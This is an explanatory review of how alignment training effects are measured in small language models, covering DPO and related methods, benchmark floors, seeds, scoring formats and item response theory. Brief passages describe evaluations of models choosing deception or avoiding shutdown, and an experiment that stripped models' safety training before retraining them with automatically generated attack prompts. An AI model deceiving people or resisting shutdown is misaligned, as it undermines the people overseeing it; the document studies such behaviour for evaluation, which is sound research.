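# Measuring the Effects of Alignment Training in Small Language Models

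## What an alignment effect is and how it is measured

Developers use alignment training to change how a language model behaves, for instance to make its answers more helpful or have it refuse dangerous requests. Researchers who study such training often work with small models because the experiments are cheap. They judge the outcome by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed way of scoring. Often the scores barely change, so it is hard to say what the experiment found.

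Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report a typical case in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answer pairs in which one answer ranks above the other. They ran fourteen benchmarks before and after training. The score went from 40.6% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university knowledge, from 26.1% to 25.9% on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, and from 3.5% to 4.1% on the competition problems of MATH. Three more tests of knowledge and reasoning also moved by less than a point. Anyone who had run only those six tests would have reported no effect. But the same training raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 37.2% to 49.5%, and on IFEval, which checks by program whether an answer obeys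 instructions such as a word limit, from 53.5% to 60.8%.

### Four readings of a flat score

A flat score can mean that the training did nothing, sometimes because the settings were poor and sometimes because there was little to gain. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained a four-billion-parameter model under 18 combinations of settings and rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. Preference training gained 176 points over the starting model, but the best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart, and the worst scored below the starting model. A null result from one combination is therefore weak evidence about the method. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found only small gains from adding preference training to a GPT-2-sized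 model that had already learned well from examples.

It can also mean that the training changed something the test does not cover. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs drawn from grade-school mathematics. Its GSM8K score rose from 31.2% to 49.1%, while its average on three general benchmarks went from 59.30% to 59.24%. Such a change can be larger when the training concerns values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of an eight-billion-parameter model on survey answers, varying only how many of the answers matched the majority view among Democrats rather than Republicans. Among the answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0.00 in one copy to 0.99 in another. A mathematics exam contains no such questions,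 so it would be a poor test for this change.

A score can also stay the same because the test is so hard for the model that it can improve a good deal without passing more problems. SmolLM-2-1.7B, another of the models that Djuhera and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, scored 1.22% on the programming test HumanEval both before and after the training, or two problems out of 164.

The last possibility is that noise hid a real change. Li trained a three-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. The two copies scored 16.45% and 12.43% on GSM8K. When scores can differ by four points between seeds, an experiment needs many more runs to detect a true effect of one point.

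These explanations can apply to different tests in the same table of results. GPQA and MMLU both offer four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. OLMo's 26% on GPQA is close to that, so the test was probably too hard to measure an effect. Its 41% on MMLU is well above guessing, so the more likely explanation there is that training on pairs of better and worse answers teaches a model little about the facts in an exam. With only one score for each condition, though, noise could also explain the result.

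### Why researchers use small models

Small language models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and those with under 1 billion count as very small. The 7 billion cutoff is a convention, and some of the most useful experiments use models with 8 billion.

The main advantage of small models is their low cost. Li completed about 240 training runs in roughly 235 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), for about 705 dollars. The compute needed rises quickly with model size. Mahadik and colleagues used about 23 GPU-hours per setting for preference training on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, and about 165 on one of 14 billion. Low cost makes it practical to repeat runs, which is the only way to find out how much a score varies by chance. Li, for example, could train twenty variants of one method with five seeds each.

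Small models also tend to have open weights, so anyone can download their parameters. Researchers can then train several copies from the same starting point, measure the probability a model assigns to an answer, and sometimes check what training the model has already had. Earlier training can affect which model they start from. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) prepared their own starting points for their smallest models because the public chat versions had already gone through preference training.

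### The training methods

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Most alignment methods come afterwards.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same prediction training on example answers. It raises the probability of the example answer to each prompt, so the model learns to imitate the examples. SFT also teaches simple formatting, such as giving an option number when a test expects one.

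Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs. Each prompt $x$ comes with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to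 the second.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its reference, with larger values keeping it closer. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, so the bracket equals about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen only to 0.63, and most of the pressure to push the answers apart remains. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss has already fallen to 0.41, and the pressure is weaker.

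This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. A wider gap also need not change which answer the model gives. If a model gives the right option a probability of 10% and a wrong one 60%, and training moves these to 20% and 50%, the model has learned something but still picks the wrong option. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers in a medical model of 0.1 billion parameters, while accuracy changed little. The loss is also a poor substitute for a test. Across five model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings of settings by DPO loss on held-out pairs correlated only weakly with rankings by benchmark (between 0.10 and 0.18).

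Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, or from a simple check such as whether the final number is right. The standard objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of the model's distance from its reference, and this is the source of the $\beta$ in DPO. Some versions, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample several answers to one prompt and learn from the differences between their rewards. If all the answers fail, there are no differences to learn from, which is a particular problem for very small models. In Li's experiments, one such method scored slightly below SFT on GSM8K at 0.5 billion parameters (32.5% against 34.0%) and clearly above it at 1.5 billion (58.0% against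 54.4%).

A more recent approach intervenes earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents to the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The documents, about 1% of the total, depict AI systems that act well when the stakes are high. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot of compute by the standards of the field.

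### The kinds of test

Every kind of test has its own zero point, and a score means little without it.

| Kind of test | How a score arises | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Share of questions on which the model picks the correct option | One divided by the number of options: 25% for four, 50% for two |
| Exact match | Share of written answers that agree with a key | About 0% |
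| Two-option behaviour question | Share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned action | 50% |
| Free answers, compared in pairs | Share of comparisons that a judge model awards to the trained copy over the untrained one | 50% |
| Free answers, rated singly | Average mark from a judge model | None |
| Multi-turn audit | Share of conversations that show the behaviour, or a mark for each | None |

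In multiple-choice tests, the model usually writes nothing; the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the highest. The result can depend heavily on the layout of the question. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a small Gemma 4 chat model that scored 0.290 on MMLU when the test left out the chat formatting. That score is close to guessing, and the paper treats it as chance. After further pretraining, the model scored 0.528 under the same protocol. Much of that gain probably came from familiarity with the format.

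A model can rarely pass an exact-match test by guessing, but it must also put its answer in the required format. The three-billion-parameter model that Li started from scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the scoring program accepted only the prescribed format, and 62.9% when the program searched the response for the number. An alignment method that only fixed the format of the final line could therefore gain about fifty points on the strict score.

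Two-option behaviour questions give the model a scenario and a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 of them with the help of a larger model, on subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown. They asked each question in eight formats, using four wordings with the options in both orders. They swapped the order because some models favour whichever option comes first. A model that always did so would score exactly 50% over both orders. Chance is the middle of the useful scale on these questions, rather than the bottom as in an exam, because a model can favour either the aligned or the misaligned action.

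For free-form answers, a judge model grades the replies. Najafi and Fyshe compared a one-billion-parameter model before and after one pass of a preference method related to DPO. They used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, two judge models, and a correction for the judges' known bias toward long answers. The trained model won 62% of the comparisons, with little loss of accuracy across ten multiple-choice tasks. A win rate of 50% would mean "no difference" here, because the opponent was the same model before training. When the opponent is a fixed reference such as GPT-4, as it was when Mahadik and colleagues used the same prompts, 50% means parity with GPT-4, and measuring the effect of training requires a second comparison.

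In a multi-turn audit, a person or another model talks with the system at length to try to draw out a particular failure, and a grader then reads the transcript. Audits can find behaviour that single questions miss. They have no score that would be expected from random guessing, so the only usable baseline is the same audit run on a copy of the model without the alignment training.

### The effect as a difference

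All of this suggests a simple definition. Let $B(M)$ be the rate at which model $M$ shows some behaviour on a given test. The alignment effect is then

$$\Delta = B(M_{\text{trained}}) - B(M_{\text{untrained}})$$

where the two models are copies that differ only in the alignment training under study, and both face the same prompts and the same scoring. "Untrained" is relative. In a study of DPO it normally means the SFT model from which DPO began. In the pretraining experiment there was no earlier self to compare with, so Tice and colleagues compared models that had read the same ordinary text with and without the extra documents. Where methods follow one another, a single before-and-after comparison at the end of the chain cannot separate the last stage from what came before, which is why Liu and colleagues ran five different sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO.

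The behaviour that $B$ records can reflect capability, propensity or both. Capability is what a model is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is able to do several things. MMLU and GSM8K measure capability. Alignment is mostly a matter of propensity, so a researcher may want alignment training to leave the MMLU score unchanged, but would be disappointed by an unchanged score on a behaviour question. Judged comparisons mix the two, since a reply can win by being better informed or more considerate. Lack of capability can also make a model look well behaved whatever its propensities, as when it is unable to follow a harmful request.

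The pretraining experiment measured the two separately. On questions whose scenarios had matching documents in the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, while average performance on seven capability benchmarks dropped by at most 4 points. The 45% calls for some caution, because a model that barely understood the choice could score close to 50% by guessing. But a model has to distinguish between the options to avoid the misaligned one as reliably as the 9% implies, in both orders. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, which suggests that the model had not just learned to recognise scenarios it had read about.

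## What preference training has been found to change in small models

The measured effects of preference training on small models range from a fraction of a point to more than thirty points. Model size explains only part of that range. The choice of test and the model's earlier training seem to matter more.

### A comparison across four model sizes

The most detailed comparison of methods comes from Li, who trained the public Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models had already learned to follow instructions. All runs used the same code and optimiser, so the algorithms differed mainly in how they computed the loss. The training data came from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. SFT trained the models on the reference solutions, while DPO and its relatives used pairs of answers that the models had generated.

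Li tested three relatives of DPO. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad. SimPO has no reference model and averages each answer's log-probability over its length. Three more algorithms, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are forms of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved, counting only answers in the prescribed format. A dash marks a combination Li did not run.

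| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

DPO raised scores by 14 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 18 points at 1.5 billion, so small models can change a good deal when the test resembles the training data. Leaving aside GSPO and CISPO, whose runs Li stopped early at 1.5 billion, the best and worst methods at that size were 19.3 points apart, or 8.9 points if SimPO is also excluded.

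On other tests the differences between methods almost vanished. Five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a spread of 0.54 points, which is less than the standard error of each score (about 0.6 points on 5,000 problems). On the average of three general benchmarks the spread was 0.47 points, and the starting model scored in the middle of the trained ones. Li reports no MATH score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether the training as a whole raised MATH scores.

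At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranked first, although it had done worse than SFT and the other preference methods at every smaller size. SFT gained less than a point. Li attributes the reversal to scale and advises against using results at 3 billion parameters or below to predict behaviour at 7 billion.

### Format, seeds and statistical power

Some of this reversal comes from the scoring rule. Li also reports flexible scores, which count a correct number in any format.

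| Model | Strict format | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, SFT raises the score by about seven points under strict scoring but lowers it by almost nineteen under flexible scoring. At 7 billion, switching from strict to flexible scoring shrinks SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to 0.7 and puts DPO in first place. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal between model sizes. Part of the reversal remains under flexible scoring, where DPO trails SFT by about six points at 1.5 billion and beats it by almost five at 7 billion.

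Format also inflates the apparent effect of scale. Li attributes the 68-point rise in DPO's score between 3 and 7 billion parameters to scale, but the rise is 42 points under flexible scoring. There are no flexible scores for the starting models at 1.5 and 7 billion, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point DPO gain at 1.5 billion came from better arithmetic rather than better formatting.

A software fault hid the variation between runs. Li's program did not pass the training seed to the component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% three times. After fixing the fault, Li trained three new copies, which scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The methods' ranking at that size did not change. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so each of those scores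 effectively comes from a single run.

In the main comparison, Li also trained the largest models differently. The smaller ones had full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter models had low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. To see whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li tried it at 3 billion parameters too and found little difference from full fine-tuning. That check may be weak, because in the original runs SFT scored 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% under both methods. Two different ways of training rarely agree to the second decimal, so the LoRA setting may not have taken effect.

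Li also compared loss functions by training 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. None beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin. ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term, came closest, averaging 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. Its p-value was 0.013, but the threshold for significance was 0.0026 because Li made 19 comparisons.

The design's chance of detecting a one-point difference was probably lower than the 80% Li reports. The five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A true advantage of one point would usually go unnoticed, and ORPO may well be better by several points. Twelve of the variants also ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, apparently because of the same fault, yet their accuracy varied, and it is unclear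 what that variation measures. Still, the results make it unlikely that any of these changes to the loss matters as much as the 18 points DPO gained over no training.

For the study of alignment, a larger limitation than any of these is that the training rewarded correct arithmetic and the evaluation did not test honesty, harm or any other value. Li's experiments show how well the methods teach a skill and an answer format.

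### Studies below 1 billion parameters

Results for very small models are less encouraging, though weaknesses in the experiments could by themselves explain the small effects. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. With full fine-tuning, SFT on 283,011 labelled pairs reached 89.87% accuracy. Adding DPO raised that to 90.05%, and DPO without SFT reached 89.46%. With LoRA, adding DPO raised accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%. Accuracy therefore depended more on the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA than on whether DPO was added to SFT. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and do not treat the differences as statistically significant.

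The task itself left DPO little to add. The preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one, so the pairs held the same information as the SFT examples. The two losses are also close relatives. Feng and Yang write their preference loss without a reference model. If $p_c$ is the probability of the correct label and $p_w$ that of the wrong one, and $\beta$ equals 1, the loss is

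$$-\log\sigma(\log p_c - \log p_w) = -\log\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_w} = -\log p_c$$

because the two probabilities add up to 1. This is exactly the SFT loss. The experiments used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes how much weight each example gets but adds no information.

The other task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. The score measured how many short runs of characters the continuation shared with the original. DPO gained at most 0.28 points on a score of about 42. The SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across 20 random sampling seeds, so the gain is no larger than ordinary variation. The training set for that result had only 65 preference pairs.

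*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) found a much bigger change in OPT-350M, a model with no previous alignment training. Pant trained it on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then used a reward model to score its replies to 50 ordinary prompts and 50 prompts containing words such as "kill". The share of replies scored as helpful rose from 22% before training to 56% after SFT, and to 66% after SFT followed by DPO.

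Harmlessness changed little. The share of harmless replies was 42% before training, 48% after SFT, 36% after DPO alone and 44% after both. Pant writes in the abstract that the combined method did best on every metric, but SFT alone did better on harmlessness by two prompts out of 50. The 42% is doubtful because the starting model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant replies, which got low rewards and so could count as harmful. Pant also chose the cut-offs for "harmful" and "helpful" after inspecting sample outputs. The comparison between methods was uneven too, since SFT updated the whole model over two passes through the data, while DPO used LoRA and made only one pass.

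The gains were smaller with a model that had already learned to chat. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with eight preference methods. A GPT-4 judge compared each version's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 32.9% of the comparisons, the DPO version 34.4% and the best version 36.0%. The standard deviation of each figure was about 1.7 points, so the 1.5-point gain from DPO could be due to chance.

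After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, DPO scored 15.0%, below the starting model's 16.4%. The best method was still slightly ahead of the starting model, at 17.1%. Yao and colleagues mostly used standard settings for the existing methods and tuned their own only a little, so better settings might have given larger gains.

### Large effects in small models

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT had learned from human demonstrations and then from human rankings of answers. GPT-3 had only learned to predict text, so it often failed to do what a prompt asked. InstructGPT would presumably have done even better against a model of its own size without the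 additional training.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports similar, more recent results from tests of whether a model follows the rules in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Adding DPO to SFT raised the scores of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 45.6% to 65.7% on one set of tests and from 38.3% to 72.0% on another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 48.5% to 67.4% and from 35.3% to 80.6% on the same tests. The smaller model gained about as much as the larger one on the first set and less on the second. The smaller model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 59.8% to 59.1%.

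The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026), which studied four chat models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers. They then repeatedly generated new attack prompts aimed at each model's current weaknesses, sampled several answers to each prompt, and had automatic graders score the answers. They used the scores to build preference pairs for the next stage of training. Each model went through five to eight stages, with about 1,000 pairs per stage.

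On six sets of attack prompts, safety scores from a separate automatic grader improved by 41.2% on average. Human safety ratings also rose. On a scale up to 5, the models' average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 before the training and from 3.2 to 3.8 after it. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in all four models.

Removing the models' safety training created much of the room for these gains. Saha and colleagues do not give safety scores for the original chat models, so it is unclear whether the final versions were safer than the ones the developers released. They also warn that results may differ for models that start with their safety training intact. The human ratings cover 30 prompts per model, with one rater for each. Still, the experiment shows that models of this size can learn from a few thousand automatically graded pairs to refuse harmful requests.

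### Why a true effect can be small

The best-supported explanation for small effects is that the benchmark has little to do with the training. The clearest evidence comes from trained models that changed on one test but not on another, which a general failure to learn cannot explain. Li's results on GSM8K and general benchmarks are one such case, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama is another. *OLMoE* (2024) contains a third. Adding DPO to SFT left OLMo-1B's GSM8K score at 12.5%, while its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 41.5% to 50.9%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 12.6 points on AlpacaEval, but its GSM8K score fell from 25.0% to 9.0%.

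There is also good evidence that earlier training often produces most of the available gain. In Pant's experiment, SFT supplied 34 of the 44 points of improvement in helpfulness. Feng and Yang's accuracy was close to its ceiling before DPO began. Yao and colleagues started from a chat model, which helps explain why their gains were so much smaller than Pant's. But DPO still added 20 and 34 points on the system-prompt tests for the Llama model, which had already gone through SFT. A model can learn from preference pairs what to avoid, such as giving in to a user who asks it to break a rule, but it can learn this only indirectly from examples of good answers.

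Poor settings explain some of the worst results. Najafi and Fyshe trained models with DPO at three values of $\beta$ and had judges compare them with their own SFT versions, so 50% means no change. At 360 million parameters, the model trained with the lowest $\beta$ won 71.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data but only 53.2% after five. At 135 million parameters, no DPO model won more than 16.3%, meaning the judges strongly preferred the SFT version. The same SFT model reached 68.1% when trained with the method that Najafi and Fyshe proposed, so it was capable of improving.

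Choosing settings by a measure internal to the training can make this worse. Najafi and Fyshe measured how often each model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one on held-out pairs. The lowest $\beta$ did best on this measure at every model size. But at 1 billion parameters, the lowest $\beta$ cut DPO's win rate from 44.7% to 11.8%, while a higher value reached 51.4%.

Settings may also account for SimPO's poor results in Li's smaller models. The SimPO loss is

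$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. To reach the margin, the bracket must equal 5, which makes the preferred answer about 150 times as probable per token as the rejected one. A model can hardly get there, so the pressure to push the answers apart never eases. In DPO the same $\beta$ multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, and a gap of 5 is easy to reach. The explanation is incomplete, though, because SimPO did well at 7 billion parameters with the same values.

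The evidence about preference data is more mixed. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from. They trained models on half of a dataset and measured the DPO loss on the other half, counting pairs with a high loss as difficult. When they trained Qwen 2.5 models on the pairs from easiest to most difficult, performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

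To test whether difficult pairs are mislabelled, Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40%. This did not help a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither did a different learning rate. The result rules out labels that are mostly reversed, but in many pairs neither answer may really be better, and a model would learn nothing from those in either order. Pant found many such pairs in the Anthropic data. The trend with model size is better evidence for Gao and colleagues' view, but it is based on the peaks of curves fitted to noisy scores at three sizes.

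A model can also learn from a preference pair without changing which answer it ranks higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking, and the loss function shows why. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher by $c$. The ranking flips only when the DPO loss for that pair falls below $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.47 if $c$ is 5, and to 0.13 if $c$ is 20. For an answer of 200 tokens, a gap of 20 is only 0.1 per token. Rankings are therefore hard to flip, and the model's own answers may change well before they do.

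The choice of preference dataset affects how much a model improves. When Djuhera and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on different datasets, its GSM8K score rose from 37.2% to between 40.4% and 52.4%, depending on the dataset. The smallest gain came from a dataset of preferences about computer code.

Small models' lack of ability limits the effects of preference training less than one might expect. A 135-million-parameter model can learn to give answers that judges prefer, and Li's 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 14 points in arithmetic. Ability matters more when a test requires knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks, because preference training mostly makes some of the answers a model can already give more likely. The accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' very small medical model changed little, perhaps because the model could give few correct answers before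 training.

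## How a test that is too hard hides a real difference

Exam designers have long faced tests that are too hard to show real differences between people. They can use item response theory to calculate how much of a difference a given test will hide.

### The item response curve

Item response theory describes each test-taker by an ability, and each question by a curve that relates ability to the probability of a correct answer. The three-parameter version, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out for language models, suits multiple-choice questions:

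$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The other symbols are:

- $\theta$, the model's ability, which researchers estimate from its pattern of right and wrong answers;
- $b$, the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model is halfway between guessing and certain success;
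- $a$, the question's discrimination, or how steeply the probability rises around that point;
- $c$, the guessing rate, normally one divided by the number of options.

On a four-option question with $c = 0.25$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, if training raises a model's ability by one unit, from −4 to −3, the expected score goes from 26.3% to 28.6%, a gain of about 2 points. If training raises the ability by the same amount, from −0.5 to 0.5, the expected score goes from 53.3% to 71.7%, a gain of about 18 points.

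The slope of the curve, $a(1-c)\sigma(1-\sigma)$, is greatest where ability equals difficulty. Far below that point, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit that ability drops (when $a = 1$). The random variation in the score hardly shrinks, because a model that guesses is sometimes right. An experimenter would therefore need about sixty times as many questions to detect the improvement at the bottom of the curve as in the middle.

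*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty, because its questions vary in difficulty. The benchmark score is the average of all the curves, so changes in a weak model's score come mostly from the few questions within its reach. The number of useful questions can be much smaller than the number in the test. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 148 of the questions identically, so those questions could not help rank the models.

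Some questions also barely separate stronger models from weaker ones at any ability level. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fitted curves to MMLU and found that college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination and were also relatively difficult. The estimates depend on which models were included in the fit, but they suggest that MMLU's hard mathematics questions would be poorly suited to detecting a small improvement.

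The same curve can describe a propensity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats prompts as questions and safe replies as correct answers, so $\theta$ measures how strongly a model tends to reply safely. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks it analyzed. A safety test can thus also have a floor, which consists of prompts that nearly every model of a given kind answers unsafely.

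### All-or-nothing scoring

When a model scores near zero, improving it can change its score even less on an exact-match test than on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a correct answer requires ten correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its chance of a correct answer is $q^{10}$. Raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the score only from about 0.6% to 2.8%. On a test with 164 problems, such as HumanEval, that is an increase from about one solved problem to four or five. The same increase in $q$, from 0.9 to 1, would raise the score from about 35% to 100%.

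Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why long answers make a test so insensitive to early progress. A strict format rule, like the one in Li's main comparison, adds another requirement that the whole answer must meet.

### The debate over sudden abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which models scored close to chance up to some critical scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric produced many of these jumps. If the probability of each correct token rises smoothly with scale, a score that requires every token in a string to be correct will stay near zero over a wide range of scales and then climb steeply.

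Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger, but when the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance, which the original tests had too few problems to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

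This disagreement matters for work with small models. If the metric creates the floor, a finer score on the same test will reveal the hidden differences, but no score will reveal them if the model has not begun to acquire the ability.

Later work supports both possibilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, jump under smoother metrics too. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the range of scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for successively larger models give only 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump.

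Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The probability that models gave to the correct MMLU option showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the threshold.

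Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and lower is better. But a model can improve its score without knowing more, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On a four-option question, a model that is always certain of a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

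Du and colleagues' threshold depends on loss rather than size, so a small model can pass it with enough training. Their 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, were trained on at most 500 billion tokens and stayed near chance on the four hard tests. Current small models are usually trained on far more text, and some, like the OLMo model that Djuhera and colleagues used, score well above chance on MMLU.

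Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that random differences between training runs can also produce jumps. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values and trained 80 such copies on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0% because they did not give valid answers. With 10%, the copies split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all scored around 25% or better. The two groups also showed up in the loss, a continuous measure.

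On this account, the probability that a run succeeds changes gradually, and a jump appears when one run happens to fail and the next succeeds. The experiment only imitates separate pretraining runs, since all copies shared most of their parameters. Still, it suggests that averages over a few seeds can be misleading. If half the copies score 0% and half score 30%, the average is 15%, but no copy scores close to that.

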